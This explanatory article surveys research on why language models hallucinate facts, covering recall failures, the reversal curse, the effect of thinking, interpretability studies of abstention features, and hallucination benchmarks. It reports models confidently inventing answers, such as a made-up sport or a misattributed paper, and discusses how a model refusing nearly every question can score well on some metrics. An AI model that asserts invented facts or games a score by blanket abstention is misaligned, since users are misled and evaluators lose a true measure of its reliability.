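Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the little-known facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the little-known ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of about 21 points. The other leading models showed the same pattern. Small models had much larger gaps in encoding, so the older explanation may have been right about the models of its time.

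Thinking helped most where direct recall was worst. For Gemini-3-Pro, it added 20.1 points on little-known facts and 11.3 on popular ones, which narrowed the gap between the two to 12.5 points.

### Questions asked in reverse

A model that has learned that A is B often can't answer a question whose answer is A. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model then given only the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random word.

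Current models show a milder form of this on real facts. When GPT-5 answered without thinking, it recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the direct order and 74% in reverse. On multiple-choice questions, nine of the 13 models scored higher on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that models learn the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

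That inference goes too far, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question about the Boardwalk without any link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. The options include "Oasis", so a model that has only learned to get from Oasis to the Boardwalk can try each band in turn and pick the one that leads to the Boardwalk.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, give a reason to doubt that such a link forms automatically. They trained small models on made-up facts, most of them in both directions, and then asked about the remaining facts in the direction the models had not seen. Models given ordinary next-token training scored close to zero. Training that hides parts of a sentence and makes the model fill them in worked much better. On invented celebrities, one version of this method scored 86.4% with BERT-Large and another 45% with a small Gemma model.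 But accuracy dropped to zero when the researchers never hid the name that the reverse question would ask for, because the models learned to give a name as the answer only if their training had made them predict it.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal states for a fact and its reverse. The two states were far apart, and in the Gemma model a simple classifier could not distinguish the change in state between a fact and its reverse from the change between two unrelated facts. This suggests that the model had stored the two directions separately. However, the classifier could detect only linear patterns, and large models trained on the whole web may behave differently. If they do store facts this way, some failures on reverse questions are encoding failures after all, and the encoding test misses them because it checks only the forward direction.

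The reversal curse can be reduced. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success on reversed facts from near zero to 50% by changing its training data. Thinking also improved GPT-5's recall by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. While thinking, a model may list likely bands and check each one forwards, as it can check the options in a multiple-choice question.

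### Why thinking helps

There is nothing to work out in a question such as where Oasis first played, so it isn't obvious why a model should need to think before answering. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with three models that can run with thinking on or off. The parameters stay the same, so any difference between the modes comes from the thinking. The models were tested on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark of short factual questions, and 1,000 built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

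The researchers sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured the share of questions with at least one right answer. Thinking raised this share for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Multi-step questions in SimpleQA Verified did not clearly benefit more than simple ones, so breaking a problem into parts can't be the main explanation for the gain.

Part of the benefit comes from extra computation. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so generating more tokens gives it more calculation before it answers. To isolate this effect, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the template questions. A single "Let me think." helped less. Performance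 improved with longer filler up to a point, about 2,000 tokens on SimpleQA Verified, and then declined.

One of the questions was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, the model answered 2019. With thinking, it gave the correct year, 2018, although its thinking contained only a restatement of the question and a plan for a web search it could not run. The model also answered 2018 with the long filler, but not with the single sentence.

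Real thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% on almost the same sets of questions. So when a question was asked only once, meaningless filler provided most of the benefit. Over many attempts, filler never fully matched real thinking, which suggests that the content of the thinking also matters.

Gekhman and colleagues call the effect of the thinking's content "factual priming". They extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with thinking switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of the same length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it answered "Jitari Malla". After seeing its own list of the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra. With filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

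These intermediate facts are a danger because nobody normally checks them. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check them. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when the thinking contained only true facts, compared with 26.4% when it contained at least one false one. On the template questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could cause both false intermediate facts and false answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with false intermediate facts still gave false answers more often, but the difference was smaller. Some of the remaining difference may be statistical noise, because some questions had as few as ten attempts of each kind. Choosing only attempts with true intermediate facts would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. Checking those facts requires a web search,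 so a purely closed-book system could not improve its accuracy this way.

### When more thinking does not help

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, confirm that some thinking is usually better than none. On the original SimpleQA, thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy from 20.1% to 41.4% and cut its wrong answers from 24.5% of all questions to 14.9%. It also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy, from 12.6% to 22.4%, but wrong answers rose more, from 29.1% to 48.1%, because the model abstained much less often. Two small Qwen models gained no accuracy on SimpleQA, perhaps because they had not stored the facts.

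Once a model was thinking, making it think longer improved accuracy little for most of the 14 models that Zhao and colleagues tested, and sometimes led to many more false answers. With gpt-oss-20b, wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points between low and high effort, and 95% of the new ones were on questions that the model had declined to answer at low effort. In one case, its thinking moved from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was the wrong year, and included made-up supporting details along the way. This is the kind of error to expect from factual priming when the primed facts are false.

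The way a model thinks may affect its recall more than how long it thinks. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling gpt-oss-20b to think step by step improved its recall by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions. The same instruction did not help with mathematics, which suggests that the model's usual way of thinking suits mathematics better than recall. The paper also found that reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers can improve recall.

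### Facts from obscure documents

WikiProfile provides little evidence about facts that appear once in an obscure document. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because developers are likely to favour it as training text, and they acknowledge that their results may not apply elsewhere. Other websites may repeat facts even from pages with few readers, so page views are a poor guide to how often a fact appears in a model's training text. Checking the questions with Google Search probably also favoured facts that are easy to find online.

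Li asks about more obscure facts, with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Many of the harder ones ask for the year a little-known institution was founded, or for a rarely cited computer scientist's field and one of their papers, employers or co-authors. The best models scored only about 22 to 28% on the hardest tier, and Li thinks some of those correct answers were lucky guesses. Thinking improved overall scores by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models, but it didn't help on the hardest tier.

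These results look more like missing facts than failed recall, but they don't prove it. The low scores are partly a result of the test's design, because Li sorted questions into tiers by which models could answer them, and the hardest tier contains those that even Gemini 3.1 Pro could not. Li takes the strong relation between size and accuracy, about 16 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, as a sign of how many facts a model can store. In the Gemma3 family, however, larger models also recalled more of what they had stored. Li did not test whether the models had encoded each fact, so a wrong answer could be a failure of either storage or recall.

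For a fact that left no trace in the parameters, there is a mathematical limit to what thinking can do. Zhao and colleagues treat thinking as further processing of what the model already contains, which can't create new information about the answer. If a question has m equally likely answers and the model contains an amount of information I about the right one, then, however long it thinks,

probability of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) ÷ log m

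For a birthday the model has never seen, I is zero and m is 365, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time, a looser limit than the 364/365 calculated earlier. The limit does not apply when the answer can be inferred from other facts, and it doesn't show how much information the model retains from a single mention.

Researchers could measure that in models whose training text is public. They would count the documents that contain each fact, as the 2022 study did, and then run the encoding test on facts that appear only once.

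## Why a model answers when it does not know

A model that has not stored a fact, or can't recall it, could still abstain, so answering anyway is a separate failure. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, had no useful information about Michael Batkin. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it made up the answer "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

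### Declining by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for the cause of this difference in the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to appear with one recognisable thing, such as a famous athlete. One group of features, which they labelled "can't answer", makes the model start its reply with an apology. Any text laid out as a conversation between a person and an assistant activates these features, and an unfamiliar name activates them more strongly. In a chat, the model therefore declines to answer unless something prevents it.

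A familiar name can keep the model from declining to answer. "Michael Jordan" activates a group of "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". The researchers tested this account by changing the features' activity. When they turned up the "known entity" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned down similar features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

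Contrary to this explanation, turning up the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the Jordan question. Changes to the features also had to be large compared with their normal activity to have an effect. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

If the account is right, a model should be most likely to answer falsely when it recognises a name but lacks the fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Some of the "known entity" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too. This is only one example, but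 it may help explain invented references, which the singleton bound explains poorly.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

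x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

x is the list of numbers that represents a token at one layer of the model, and b is a constant. Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and each a is that feature's current activity, which is usually zero. Researchers strengthen a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to x.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then looked for features that were active on the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse, across all four categories. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers. In the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, the "unknown" feature was active on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and the incorrect film title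 "20 Angry Men".

Turning up the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the model decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often. Turning up the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often. In one case, the model had declined to answer a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when the "known" feature was turned up. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

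The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. Certain parts of the model, called attention heads, copy facts about a name to where the answer will appear. These heads attend less to unknown names, and turning up the "unknown" feature made them attend less even to known ones. It may therefore be hard to tell whether the feature signals that a fact is missing or causes the model to fail to recall it. The study's labels don't distinguish the two either, because a model can get every question about a name wrong despite having stored the facts.

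When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, so asking directly was a poor test of its knowledge. But a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model partly predicted errors before the answer began. The feature normally responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation. Given a pair of questions, one that the model would answer correctly and one that it would get wrong, the feature's activity identified the one it would get wrong about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model had not declined any of these questions, so a partial signal of ignorance is evidently not enough to make a model abstain.

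### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, investigated how such a signal can fail to change the answer. They started with the moment before a model produces its first token. At that point it has given every possible token a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. The researchers collected the tokens with which models typically start to decline, and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. They defined the margin as

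Δ = score of the best answering token − score of the best declining token

If the margin Δ is zero or more, the best answering token is at least as probable as the best declining one. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25, which made the best answering token about 26 times as probable as the best declining one (e^3.25 ≈ 26). In 97.6% of cases, the sign of Δ at the first token matched whether the full reply answered or declined.

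The team tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. On average, the margin favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The models also made the opposite error, declining about 32% of the answerable questions in the half set aside for testing.

The margin helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a randomly chosen pair with one of each, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81% of the time. But many unanswerable questions still had margins above zero.

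To find out which parts of a model produce the margin, Nguyen and colleagues split the margin into contributions from the model's components. A model's final state is the sum of the outputs of its attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. The margin is therefore approximately a constant plus one contribution from each component, positive if it favours answering and negative if it favours declining.

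They then gave each component a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on) and left the rest of the model unchanged:

1. They adjusted the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from those settings, they adjusted the dials again while adding pressure to turn everything on.
3. They went back to the settings from step 1 and did the same with pressure to turn everything off.

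Components that didn't matter turned on or off according to the pressure. The researchers called a component commitment-promoting if it stayed on despite pressure to turn off, and abstention-promoting if it stayed off despite pressure to turn on. Together, these groups form the "commit-abstain circuit", which contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%.

The components that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers. On average, the contributions favoured answering through the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model ended up declining. The total then fell sharply when the model correctly declined, but when it wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through and fell too late. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the push to answer builds up early and the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

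The experiments only partly support this. Strengthening the commitment-promoting components up to threefold raised the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 41.8%, and strengthening the abstention-promoting components lowered it to 19.7%. But removing the commitment-promoting components also made the models answer more. Switches from abstaining to answering (31.7%) far outnumbered switches the other way (3.4%), and the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions much less reliably.

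The circuit clearly affects whether the model answers, but "commitment-promoting" may be a misleading name for some of its components. The procedure keeps a component on if it adds more to the margin for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones. A component could meet that condition by pushing the model to decline unanswerable questions, and removing it would then lead to more answers.

The 27% does not measure how often models make up facts they haven't learned. One of the three benchmarks contains questions that nobody can answer definitively. The other two are open-book tests, which pair a text with a question about something the text leaves out. In both cases, the question or the text can show that there is no answer to give. A question about an obscure person's birthday has an answer, but nothing in the question shows whether a particular model has learned it. Nguyen and colleagues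 state that they did not study wrong answers to answerable questions.

### When answering is the default

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, with thinking switched off. Some were about well-known facts, some were about obscure facts that were probably in the training text, and the rest were about events after the model's training data was supposed to end. The model answered 30% of the questions correctly and 51% wrongly, and declined to answer 19%.

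The only questions the model declined to answer were about later events. It answered all 296 questions about earlier facts and got 156 wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong winner of the Best Actor award at the 1968 Academy Awards, which went to Rod Steiger. Nearly all the questions about later events mentioned a year, so the model seems to have declined in response to recent dates rather than gaps in its knowledge.

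Kazei also searched a dictionary of 32,768 features for one that marked false answers. He found none, but he found features that marked declining. He infers that this model answers by default and declines as an exception, which is the reverse of the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The dictionary reproduced the model's internal states only roughly, so a feature for false answers could be missing from it, but the model's behaviour fits his explanation.

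Kazei groups Gemma 2 with Claude as a model that declines by default, but Ferrando and colleagues' results don't settle whether Gemma 2 does. An "unknown" feature that makes a model decline when active would be just as useful in a model that answers by default, and turning up the "known" feature had only a slight effect. The two models may also work differently, since turning up the features for unfamiliar names in Claude was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan.

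Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three reasons for declining to answer in Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a harmful request. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in the part that gave the model a reason to decline. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real name with an invented one, so "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" became "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" For each reason, they subtracted the model's average internal state on the answerable questions from its average on the others to get a direction. Adding this direction to the model's state in the middle layers made the model decline more often and subtracting it made the model decline less often, while random directions had no clear effect.

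The three directions overlapped a little. The directions for missing knowledge and harmful requests had a similarity of 0.19, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Even so, changing one could affect the other. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B who played Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. Its first answer was that it couldn't recall any such character. After they subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it named Emily Lacey, an actress it had made up. Training a model to refuse fewer harmless requests might therefore also make it admit ignorance less often, although Itai and colleagues did not test this.

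Kazei also found a direction that controlled declining, but its effect was shallower. He added it fairly strongly in the last layers, just before the first token. Of 30 replies that had been wrong, 97% now began with a phrase such as "As of", but only 30% declined, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with such a phrase, without changing its internal state, worked about equally well.

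Itai and colleagues found that intervening in the middle layers could change the model's thinking. In one example, Qwen3-4B first gave a confident date for a bill about the US Pledge of Allegiance. After the intervention, its response mentioned that there were several bills and included a question about which one the user meant. The results probably differ because the last layers mostly determine the next word, while the decision to decline forms earlier. The two experiments used different models and questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

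Kazei's opposite push, which made the model more willing to answer, shows most clearly that declining and knowing are separate. It turned most of the declined questions into wrong answers and very few into right ones, so it revealed little hidden knowledge. Of the 30 replies that had been correct, 28 stayed correct, so it also did little damage to the model's recall of facts.

### Why the invented answer is plausible

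Once a model starts to answer, it continues as usual with tokens that are probable given the question. Even if it has no information about Michael Batkin, it can name a sport because the sentence calls for one. If it has learned that Karpathy works on deep learning, a famous deep-learning paper is a reasonable guess. The model can therefore get the type of answer right, and often the period and field, without having the fact.

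The false answers that Qwen3-1.7B gave with the highest probability were mostly recognisable names from the right time and category. The model gave their tokens an average probability of about 95%. Across all of Kazei's questions, the average was about 90% for correct replies and 86% for other replies, too small a difference for token probabilities alone to serve as a warning. In an earlier trial, when asked who won baseball's World Series in 2009, the model replied that the St. Louis Cardinals had beaten the New York Yankees. It had named the actual winners, the Yankees, as the losing team.

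A common association can also displace a rare one. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) gave a model a description of Elon Ganor, a technology entrepreneur and photo artist who founded several companies. The model assigned a much higher probability to "Elon Musk" than to "Elon Ganor". The researchers identified the words that best matched the model's internal state and found that "technology entrepreneur" and similar phrases clustered around "Musk".

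Pretraining makes this kind of error likely. Suppose a thousand training passages connect "technology entrepreneur" with Musk for every one that connects it with Ganor. A model that predicts the training text well will strongly favour Musk unless it has learned to give enough weight to the rarer detail, such as the photography. The model also has to get from a description to a name, as with the reverse questions about Oasis.

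Bhatia and colleagues argue that such associations are the main cause of hallucination, but their evidence is narrower than that claim. Most of their tests used models with about a billion parameters or fewer and puzzles about ambiguous words, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river. In one case, the state of a small Qwen model moved from words about rivers to words about money in its later layers, and the model gave the financial meaning. Errors were much more common when the final state matched the wrong meaning. The researchers did not count how often Musk or Ganor appeared in the training text, so frequency is a likely but unproven explanation for the error involving those names.

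### What later training teaches

Developers teach a model to decline to answer after pretraining, and this training seems to build on what the model has already learned. Ferrando and colleagues found features that signal unfamiliar names in base models, and the same features controlled declining in the chat versions. Later training had apparently connected these existing features to the new response.

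Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. On PopQA, a benchmark with many questions about little-known subjects, Llama 3.2 3B declined 62.9% of the questions and Qwen3-1.7B only 1.7%. Kazei thinks the most plausible reason is a stage in Llama 3's training in which its developers found questions the model confidently got wrong and trained it to decline them. He found no equivalent in the published descriptions of Qwen3 and Gemma, though Ferrando and colleagues point out that Gemma 2's developers reported using some examples that encourage declining. The Llama and Qwen models also differ in many other ways, so a proper test would vary only this stage within a single family of models.

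Later training can also teach a model to answer questions when it lacks the information. Suppose a sample conversation gives the correct birthday of an obscure person. The example teaches the model to recall the date if it learned it in earlier training, but to guess if it did not. Rewarding correct guesses without penalising wrong ones could have a similar effect.

In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues trained one of Google's PaLM 2 models further on closed-book questions, varying the share whose answers the model did not already know. The model learned the unfamiliar answers more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, it made more errors on other questions, including some about facts it had known before. Stopping the training early or leaving out the unfamiliar examples reduced the harm. The researchers did not examine the model's internal workings, so the experiment can't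 show whether the training had weakened a tendency to decline questions or damaged recall.

Whether an example is harmful in this way also depends on the model. An accurate answer that a large model has already learned could teach a smaller model to guess if the smaller one hasn't learned it. Developers who reuse the same sample conversations for models of different sizes would therefore need to check what each model has learned.

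## How the error rate is measured

A model can answer a closed-book question correctly, answer it wrongly or abstain. The usual measures of error combine the counts of these three outcomes in different ways, so they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

Let c be the number of correct answers, w the number of wrong ones, a the number of abstentions and N the number of questions. Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions. Model A gets 680 right and 220 wrong, and abstains on 100. Model B gets 500 right and 25 wrong, and abstains on 475.

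| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c ÷ N | 68% | 50% |
| Coverage | (c + w) ÷ N | 90% | 52.5% |
| Selective risk | w ÷ (c + w) | 24.4% | 4.8% |
| Hallucination rate | w ÷ (w + a) | 68.8% | 5% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − w) ÷ N | 46 | 47.5 |

Model A's accuracy is 18 points higher than model B's, but B's net score is 1.5 points higher. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which treats a wrong answer as doing as much harm as a right answer does good. With a penalty of half a point, A would lead by 57 to about 49. With a penalty of two points, B would lead by 45 to 24. The models tie at a penalty of about 0.92 points, so lowering the penalty slightly from one point could reverse the ranking.

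Any guess with some chance of being right raises a model's expected accuracy. Because the net score penalizes wrong answers, a guess raises the expected net score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

### What a 69% hallucination rate means

Fewer than a quarter of Model A's answers are false, but its hallucination rate is 69% because the rate leaves out the 680 questions it got right. The rate covers only the other 320, of which A answered 220 wrongly and abstained on 100. The share of all questions that received a false answer is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not get right, which for A is 69% of 32%, or 22%.

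The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. If A learned the answers to the 100 questions on which it now abstains, it would still give the same 220 false answers, but its rate would rise to 100%. The rate is also calculated on a different set of questions for each model, 320 for A and 500 for B. It measures how a model behaves when it can't give the right answer. A reader who wants to know how far to trust an answer needs the selective risk instead.

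### SimpleQA and its successor

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of 4,326 short questions with short answers. Older collections such as TriviaQA had become too easy to distinguish between the best models. When SimpleQA was released, GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% on it. A grading model compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

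Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the collection to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. Many of the originals were near-copies, including 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. The researchers kept one question per source and removed others that were too similar. They dropped a further 809 because the websites with the answers had restricted the use of their text for AI training. Then they balanced the topics and types of answer, and corrected or removed questions on which sources disagreed.

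The new grading rules also allow a range for about half of the numerical answers. For example, the reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282. An answer of 8,333 was wrong under the old rules, but the new ones accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Small counts, such as the number of games a player appeared in, must still be exact.

The main score for both versions is the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. In the symbols above, it is 2c ÷ (N + c + w). Model A scores 72% and model B 66%, so the F-score penalizes wrong answers less than the net score does.

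The comparison between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 in the 2025 results depends on the measure used. GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions and got 50.9% of all questions right, while Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% and got 19.2% right. These figures give a hallucination rate of 89% for GPT-5 and 20% for Claude. But the selective risk was 46% for both, so when the models did answer, they were equally likely to be wrong. GPT-5 had a much higher F-score, 52.3 compared with 28.3 for Claude.

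### Google's FACTS suite

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the FACTS suite, which has four parts. Three test answers about images, answers after a web search and answers based on a supplied document. The fourth, the parametric part, is closed-book and has 2,104 questions. The researchers started from topics that interest many users, picked the least frequent of these, and kept the questions that were difficult for a set of open-source models. People then checked the questions.

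As in WikiProfile, every answer appears in Wikipedia, so a wrong answer is less likely to mean that the model never met the fact.

In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy on the parametric part, 76.4% (±1.8 points). GPT-5 scored 55.8% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%. Abstentions lower accuracy as much as wrong answers do, so Claude's low score could reflect either missing knowledge or caution.

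### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, built a test around the net score. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from textbooks, official documentation and similar sources, then revised or rejected the unclear ones. For example, it changed "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?", which makes sense only to someone looking at the source, into a self-contained question about JavaScript. The firm also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard enough.

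Before each question, the model receives an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then grades the reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question that requires the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Partially correct answers do not change the net score, but they count among the questions the model did not get right.

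In October 2026 the firm released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Version 1.1 also uses a newer grading model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions are harder, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

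### The latest scores

When the test first appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and gave more false answers than true ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26%, but it also gave more false answers than true ones because its accuracy was 16%.

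The table gives the leading results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November 2026. The words in brackets are effort settings, which control how much a model thinks before it answers. The leaderboard also labels all the Claude entries "Default Fallback".

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% |
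| Hallucination rate (lowest) | Gemini 4 Argon (high), 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 11% | Command A+, 14% |
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 54 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 46 |

No model is in the top three for both accuracy and hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. The difference, 22%, is the share of questions it got wrong. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 69% (22 of the 32% it did not answer correctly), the same proportions as model A.

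Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy, also calculated from its other two scores, is about 59%. It gave false answers to roughly 5% of the questions. Compared with Fable 5.1, it answered 9% fewer questions correctly but made about a fifth as many errors. Excluding partial answers, about 7% of Carbon's answers were false, compared with 24% of Fable's.

Gemini 4 Argon guessed the least, with a hallucination rate of 4%, but its net score was not in the top three. Its accuracy therefore can't have been much above 48%, about 20 points below that of the most accurate model.

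The best net score rose from 4.8 to 54 in a year, even though the test had become harder. Some of the gain came from answering more questions correctly, since the highest accuracy rose from 39% to 68%. A large part came from abstaining more often, since none of the leading models of 2025 combined high accuracy with a hallucination rate close to 11%.

### What happens when a model refuses nearly everything

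Even very large models can have high hallucination rates. The June blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) quotes AA-Omniscience rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters), 86% for GPT-5.5 and 28% for GLM-5.2. A tiny model that could answer almost nothing correctly could still have a lower rate than all three by declining nearly every question.

Suppose such a model got 20 of 1,000 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstained on 970. Its hallucination rate would be 10 ÷ 980, or 1%, although a third of the answers it gave were false. Its net score would be 1.

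Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their measure. A model that refused every question would get a net score of zero, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 in November 2025. They suggest halving the penalty for wrong answers, so that a model that answers everything and is right half the time would score 25 instead of zero. The best models now score around 50, so refusing everything no longer gives a model a high rank.

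AA-Omniscience counts for 15% of Artificial Analysis's overall index of model ability. Accuracy accounts for ten of those percentage points and a low hallucination rate for the other five. A model that refused every question would receive all five points for its low hallucination rate.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

All of these tests favour questions that models get wrong. This keeps the scores from bunching near 100%, but it makes the error rates much higher than they would be on a random sample of questions. In SimpleQA Verified, correcting or removing bad questions and introducing the new numerical ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 54.0 to 58.4. The researchers then discarded the 73 questions that three leading models had all answered correctly, which lowered the score to 55.6.

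The choice of questions can also be unfair to particular models. Haas and colleagues picked questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed. Of the 13 models they later tested, three did significantly worse on the new version of SimpleQA than on the original. One was GPT-4o, and the other two, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, came from the same company as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One would expect this if related models fail the same questions, but Haas and colleagues made other changes at the same time.

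A model might have an advantage on questions it wrote. Jackson and colleagues warn that GPT-5's wording could also suit other models in its family, and they propose using several models to write the questions in future versions.

### Wrong reference answers

Sometimes the model is right and the reference answer is wrong. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, cites a test that gives the number of NATO members as 15, although there are now 32. The Jais team had three language models check 15 sets of test questions and removed the questions that all three flagged as faulty, 5.3% of the total. Some of the sets test mathematics or cultural knowledge rather than facts, and the check would have missed any error that even one model failed to flag.

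The problem was larger in SimpleQA. Haas and colleagues checked the remaining 1,218 questions for conflicting sources and removed 145 of them (12%). Some were ambiguous rather than wrong, but a true answer to an ambiguous question can also be marked wrong.

Wrong reference answers distort the scores of careful models the most. Suppose 5% of the reference answers in the 1,000-question test are wrong. Even if all 525 of model B's answers were true, the grader would mark about 26 of them wrong, more than the 25 errors B has in the example. A published hallucination rate of 4 or 5% could therefore consist largely of errors in the test. The same fault would make much less difference to model A, which has 220 errors.

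### Grading the answers

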